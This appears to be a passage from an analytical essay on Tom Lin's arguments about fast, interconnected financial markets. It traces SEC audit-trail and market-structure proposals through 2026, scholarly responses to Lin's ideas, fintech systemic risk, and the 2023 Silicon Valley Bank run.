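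Too much agreement among regulators can also be dangerous, because if every bank measures risk in the same approved way, they may all sell the same assets at the same time. Lin acknowledges this and asks for "smarter coordination", but leaves others to decide which rules should be shared. Regulators could reasonably agree internationally on what firms must report and when trading must stop, and let capital requirements vary with the risks a firm takes.

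Lin supports sunset provisions partly for psychological reasons. He argues that lawmakers overestimate a danger just after a disaster and then grow attached to whatever rules they have. An expiry date forces them to reconsider the rules with better information.

Lin cites two law professors who disagree, John Coffee and Rebecca Kysar. Coffee believes that lawmakers can overcome the financial industry's resistance only after a catastrophic crash. If so, a good rule that expired in a boom would be very hard to replace. Kysar argues that temporary laws disrupt planning and create political problems. She has also described how interest groups use campaign contributions and lobbyists to win votes on tax law. Each renewal of a temporary law would give them another opportunity to do this.

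Lin says that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but he doesn't explain why. His remark that rules become orphans in good times supports Coffee's view. Lin's best point is that he would put expiry dates on deregulation too. If the exemptions for credit default swaps had had an expiry date, Congress would have had to defend them at regular intervals. Even so, a compulsory review that left the rule in force would bring most of the benefit with less risk, and Lin's principle allows for such a review.

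### Changes to market rules up to late 2026

The consolidated audit trail, a database that tracks orders for shares and options across all US markets, has developed as one would expect from the three weaknesses Lin described. The SEC adopted the rule behind it, Rule 613, on 11 July 2012, and Lin later praised it as an improvement in disclosure. According to the Federal Register (2026), the agency did not approve the detailed plan until 15 November 2016, more than six years after the Flash Crash.

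The project also tested private regulation under public oversight, since the SEC left the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory bodies to build and run the system. The annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. The SEC (2026) attributed part of the increase to heavier trading than it had expected. Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that industry observers have long blamed divided control for weakening the incentive to save money.

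The SEC approved some savings in September 2025 and opened a full review the following April with its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). On 20 November 2026 it proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report substantially the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe all supported public funding. Their support is unsurprising, because the industry pays for the present system. The plan would give one agency clear responsibility, but it would also make the audit trail depend on the congressional budgets that Lin considered a weakness.

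Collecting so much information in one place also creates a target for hackers. The American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Earlier in 2026 the SEC permanently stopped the collection of personally identifiable information, as Randall noted. This should limit the harm from a breach, but it may take longer to find out who was behind a suspicious order.

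The proposal would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. That is a long time in modern trading. Nasdaq reported a round-trip time of 98 microseconds around 2011, and at that speed about 510 orders could make the trip one after another in 50 milliseconds. If one firm's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, investigators comparing the two could put events in the wrong order and misjudge which firm reacted first. The audit trail can still show who traded and how much.

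Another proposal would undo part of the 2005 rules that encouraged computer trading. According to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), the SEC proposed on 11 June 2026 to repeal the order protection rule, which generally stops a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than a protected quote elsewhere. The proposal would also lift a restriction on quotes that lock or cross, which happens when a buyer's bid on one exchange equals or exceeds a seller's offer on another.

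According to Mondaq's summary, the SEC believes that markets are now automated and interconnected enough to work without this protection, whereas Lin saw automation and interconnection as reasons for more care. Repeal would remove one legal link between markets, but programs that profit from price differences would still connect them. Citadel Securities warned that small investors and public exchanges could suffer, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. The SEC's June proposal set no date for a final vote. In October, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that proposed changes to Regulation NMS, the 2005 rules, could come in early 2027.

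US stock exchanges are also moving to trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, partly in response to cryptocurrency and prediction markets, according to The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reported that the exchange NYSE Arca was due to start on Sunday 6 December 2026, with temporary protections against volatility and revised rules for halting trading. Alternative trading systems had already been offering trading outside exchange hours for about three years. Some of the demand had therefore gone to other venues before the exchanges and their regulators caught up, much as one would expect from Lin's fourth principle.

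The New York Stock Exchange plans 20 percent price limits for its overnight session, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). Accenture's shares traded at $40 before their collapse in the Flash Crash. A 20 percent limit measured from that price would have stopped trades below $32, so nobody could have sold the shares for a cent. But a price limit doesn't bring in buyers, so investors may be unable to sell until the price recovers or the limit moves. Fewer people will probably be on duty at 3 a.m. to notice a faulty program, which makes automatic controls at the trading firms more important.

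## How scholars received the article, and later tests of its two ideas

On 22 April 2014, Lin summarized the article for Harvard Law School's forum on corporate governance, opening with *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's new book about high-frequency trading. A week later he sent the article to the SEC, which had held a roundtable on cybersecurity on 26 March.

The letter changed the argument slightly. In the article, speed and connections are dangerous in themselves, so an honest mistake can be enough to start a crisis. In the letter, Lin told the SEC that cybersecurity threats to fast, linked markets could create the two risks. He raised only two of his ten principles, incentives for firms and a larger role for private regulation. He left out slowing down, the principle closest to "too fast to save", although he was writing to the agency that approves the stock exchanges' circuit breakers. The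 subject of the roundtable probably explains the choice, although Knight Capital's losses less than two years earlier had not involved a hacker.

### Who cited the article, and for what

Scholars who later worried about the same dangers mostly did not use Lin's terms. In *Regulating Fintech* (2018), William Magnuson, a law professor at Texas A&M University, cites *The New Financial Industry* in a footnote about how asset managers use computers. He argues that small firms can endanger the whole financial system, which is a large part of what Lin meant by "too linked to fail". But when he discusses links between firms, he quotes Zachary Gubler's phrase "too interconnected to fail". Gubler had used it in 2012 in the Alabama Law Review, which published Lin's article two years later.

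Hilary Allen's *Driverless Finance* (2019) comes even closer to Lin's subject. Allen, a law professor at American University, has one section on the speed of financial programs and another on programs that all act alike. She cites the law professors Saule Omarova and Yesha Yadav there, and the economists Andrei Kirilenko and Andrew Lo, who joke that things "will go wrong faster and bigger when computers are involved". She does not cite Lin in either section.

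So Lin's two phrases had little influence on these writers, who did not criticize them either. Magnuson does disagree with a different article, from 2015, in which Lin argued that an automated investment adviser such as Wealthfront has merely replaced a human intermediary with a computerized one, and he counts Lin among the commentators who doubt that "fintech" is really new. Magnuson uses the word for companies that provide financial services mainly through apps and websites, and he thinks they differ from earlier financial technology because they sell directly to consumers.

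Lin (2019) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law*, where systemic risk is now one of four dangers, alongside "artificial codes", biased data and "virtual threats". His tone is also warmer. He opened the 2014 article by announcing that machines were taking over Wall Street. In *Implications of Financial Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Lin (2019) first credits artificial intelligence with making finance faster, more accessible and more profitable.

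That December, the House Financial Services Committee (2019) cited the new article in a document that also covers the automation of banking jobs. But the link beside the citation is the one Lin had given the SEC for *The New Investor*.

### Can small firms endanger the system?

Lin's case for "too linked to fail" lacked evidence that serious trouble can begin at small firms. Magnuson tries to fill the gap by naming four conditions that make a market dangerous:

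- a sudden shock can easily bring down its firms
- shocks have several routes from one firm to another
- people cannot tell which firms are sound
- the market as a whole is large.

The list does not include the size of individual firms. A big bank may even be less likely to fail than a small company, because it has more capital and more lines of business.

Fintech firms easily meet the first condition. Betterment, an automated investment adviser, had fewer than 200 employees and sold only investment advice. Virtual-currency companies in North America averaged 12 employees. In 2016 a hacker took $50 million in Ethereum's currency from an investment fund called the DAO. The fund shut down, and the currency's price fell 38 percent in an hour. In a separate crash in June 2017, the price fell from $335 to ten cents within minutes.

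Magnuson's case on the other conditions is more mixed. Hackers could exploit weaknesses that many firms share, and automated advisers might all sell at once. Most fintech firms publish little about themselves. Some lending websites earn a fee on each loan they arrange but leave the losses to the investors who fund it, so they have a short-term reason to arrange bad loans. A 2016 survey of more than a thousand fintech companies valued the industry at about $870 billion, or less than $1 billion per company on average, compared with $240 billion for JPMorgan Chase alone.

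None of this shows that the failure of a small fintech firm has ever damaged the wider economy. Magnuson writes that such firms "fail regularly and with minimal disruption to the broader financial system". He says this to argue that governments could support fintech markets in a crisis without encouraging recklessness, since everyone would know that any one firm might still be allowed to fail. But the concession fits poorly with his claim that markets made up of small firms can be riskier than large banks. There had also been many failures to learn from, as one study he cites found that half of all Bitcoin exchanges lasted no more than 381 days.

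His evidence better supports the narrower claim that many small firms can together do as much damage as a large one. A thousand lenders with $100 million each can lose as much as one lender with $100 billion if they all misjudge the same borrowers, even if they owe each other nothing. Lin's crowded trade works the same way, and it is a different problem from one firm's failure spreading to the next.

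### Would the industry police itself?

Lin trusted large banks to monitor each other because they are exposed to one another and understand the products. Magnuson's account suggests that this could work for large banks but fail for small firms. Companies are more willing to cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again, can see who is cheating and have a large stake in the outcome. In 2008 the heads of the biggest Wall Street banks could meet in one room to discuss the impending failure of Lehman Brothers, though their meeting did not save it. By 2015 there were more than 1,250 crowdfunding companies, which raise money from large numbers of people online, and that is far too many for each to monitor the rest.

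A firm's size also affects how much it gains from making the system safer. Suppose a precaution costs a firm $1 million and spares the whole industry $20 million in losses. A bank that receives a tenth of the benefit gains $2 million, so the precaution pays for itself. A lender that receives a hundredth gains only $200,000 and will skip it, even though the industry as a whole would benefit. This is awkward for Lin because "too linked to fail" adds most to "too big to fail" when it is applied to small firms, which have the least reason to regulate themselves.

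Magnuson still wants fintech firms to police one another, because they know their products better than any regulator does. He proposes collective sanctions to give them a reason to do so. For example, if too many of the loans arranged by lending websites go bad, regulators would tighten the rules for all the websites. But the tighter rules would take effect just when the industry was weakest, and a firm that expected to be gone within a year would have little to fear from them. His other suggestion, that firms pay into an insurance fund beforehand, avoids both problems and resembles the fund Lin proposed.

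Allen objects to private regulation because even a programmer who cared deeply about financial stability could not see what everyone else's programs were about to do. Regulators have both the duty to look at the whole system and the data to do it. Allen concludes that many of the dangers are "simply not susceptible to solution by private sector means". Lin had accepted part of this argument when he discussed disclosure, but he did not apply it to self-regulation.

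Other scholars' views are closer to Lin's. Allen reports that Yadav and Chris Brummer, another law professor, expect the need for industry self-governance to grow as technology outpaces regulators. They may well be right about the need, but firms will not necessarily meet it. Allen also leaves some role for the industry. She hopes that regulators and programmers will work together while the technology is still new enough to change.

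Allen's main proposal is that developers should need a regulator's approval before they use a new financial program. Omarova had proposed something similar for complex financial products in 2012. Under Allen's version, regulators could run the program in a test instead of reading its source code, which is a poor guide to its behavior and which trading firms guard closely. Developers would also have to explain how the program works, and Allen expects some to simplify or drop programs they could not explain.

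Prior approval would probably not have prevented Knight Capital's losses, because the new code would have passed a test and the mistake was in how it was installed. Allen also wants regulators to supervise firms after approval, which would have been more likely to catch the mistake.

Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, would put more weight on people inside the firm. They favor making managers responsible for its artificial intelligence, in some cases with help from an independent review committee. This would have suited Knight better, because its staff had time to act but no instructions. The firm in Haldane's example had only seconds, so this would have helped it only if a manager had insisted on an automatic limit beforehand.

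### Contracts that carry themselves out

Allen also explains how a machine-speed error could do damage through debts, which Lin's article does not. Banks issue contingent convertible bonds, or "cocos", which turn from debt into shares if the bank's capital falls below a set level. For many of these bonds, the level is 5.125 percent of the bank's risk-adjusted assets. In Allen's hypothetical example, such a bond is a smart contract, a program that carries out its own terms, and it takes the capital figure directly from the bank's computer model.

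If the bank's true figure is 12 percent but a fault makes the model output 5 percent, the bond converts immediately. Investors take the conversion as a sign of serious trouble and stop lending to the bank, which may then really run short of money. With a paper bond, somebody would have had to carry out the conversion and could have checked the figure first.

Courts and central banks have often relaxed contracts to stop a crisis from getting worse, and a self-executing contract may leave them no time to do so. Allen therefore proposes that regulators require a pause that an outside arbitrator or official could trigger. She also suggests keeping such contracts on shared electronic records run by identifiable parties, who could quickly reverse a mistake.

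Even without these rules, some harm that happens too fast to prevent can be reversed afterward. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash. After the theft from the DAO, the programmers and the people who validated transactions changed the network's rules to return the stolen currency. But reassuring lenders who had already abandoned a bank would be harder than reversing a payment.

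### Programs that make the same choices

Two simple programs can produce an absurd result if each responds to the other. Allen mentions the biology book *The Making of a Fly*, whose price on Amazon rose from a few dollars to more than $23 million because two sellers' programs each set a price based on the other's. The mistake was harmless because nobody had to buy the book. In a financial market, other people may have to trade at the mistaken price or use it to value their own holdings.

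Automated investment advisers raise a related concern. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, found that most of the firms it surveyed sorted customers into five to eight investor profiles. A company with half a million customers and eight profiles would have an average of 62,500 people in each. If its program underestimated the risk of an investment, it could steer tens of thousands of people into that investment and later advise them all to sell. Human advisers also follow fashions, but they are less likely to change their advice at the same moment.

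Programs that learn from data might reduce the problem by tailoring their advice more closely to each customer. They might also make it worse, because many of them would learn from the same market history. Crises are rare, so this history contains few examples of how to respond to one. Allen suggests that regulators run simulated crises to train the programs. Training them all on the same simulations could make them even more alike, so she wants the scenarios to change regularly.

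Dependence on the same suppliers is a simpler danger. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, warned that many financial uses of machine learning relied on fairly few outside developers and service providers. A fault at one of them could affect firms that neither lend to each other nor own the same investments. This comes close to "too linked to fail", except that the supplier may not be a financial firm, so financial regulators may have little authority over it.

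All this was a warning about what could happen. The same board concluded in June 2017 that new financial technology posed "no compelling financial stability risks" at the time. Allen replied that these businesses had not yet been through a downturn. She also quoted Douglas Arner and colleagues, who observed that an innovation can go from "too small to care" to "too big to fail" very quickly. The possibility of such rapid growth is a reason to collect data early, but it is not evidence of harm.

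There is more evidence about fast trading. Lin had predicted more flash crashes, and one hit the market for US government bonds in October 2014, eight months after his article went to press. Shares in individual companies, including Walmart and Google, have had smaller ones. Magnuson cites a 2016 study of the Tokyo Stock Exchange that found high-frequency trading could increase the risk of such crashes. But Allen acknowledged in 2019 that trading glitches had not yet caused irreversible damage to the system. Firms had also begun to pause trading themselves. Betterment did so for several hours when markets plunged after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016.

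### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 a run on an ordinary bank, Silicon Valley Bank in California, tested both of Lin's ideas. The bank served technology companies and their investors and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. By the Federal Reserve's figures, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday, together roughly four fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning.

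Nobody could have organized a private rescue at that speed, so "too fast to save" describes the bank's last two days well. But people decided to move their money, and computers only helped them share their fears and act quickly. The underlying problem had also built up slowly, as the bank's long-term bonds lost value while interest rates rose during 2022. Its managers and supervisors had months to act.

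The important links were among the depositors, so the run was more like a crowded trade than a chain of unpaid debts between banks. Many depositors were young companies backed by the same investment firms, and they heard the same warnings at the same time. More than 90 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, so each company had good reason to withdraw its money before the others did.

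The trouble still spread to Signature Bank in New York, which also suffered a run. Regulators closed it on Sunday 12 March. That evening the US government promised to protect all deposits, however large, at Signature and Silicon Valley Bank, which had both already failed. The Federal Reserve also offered emergency loans to other banks.

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, but it had been regulated much more lightly than the giant banks. When it failed, officials had to invoke an exception for systemic risk to protect its depositors. The episode supports Lin on this point, because the government decided that the failure threatened the wider system only after the run had begun.
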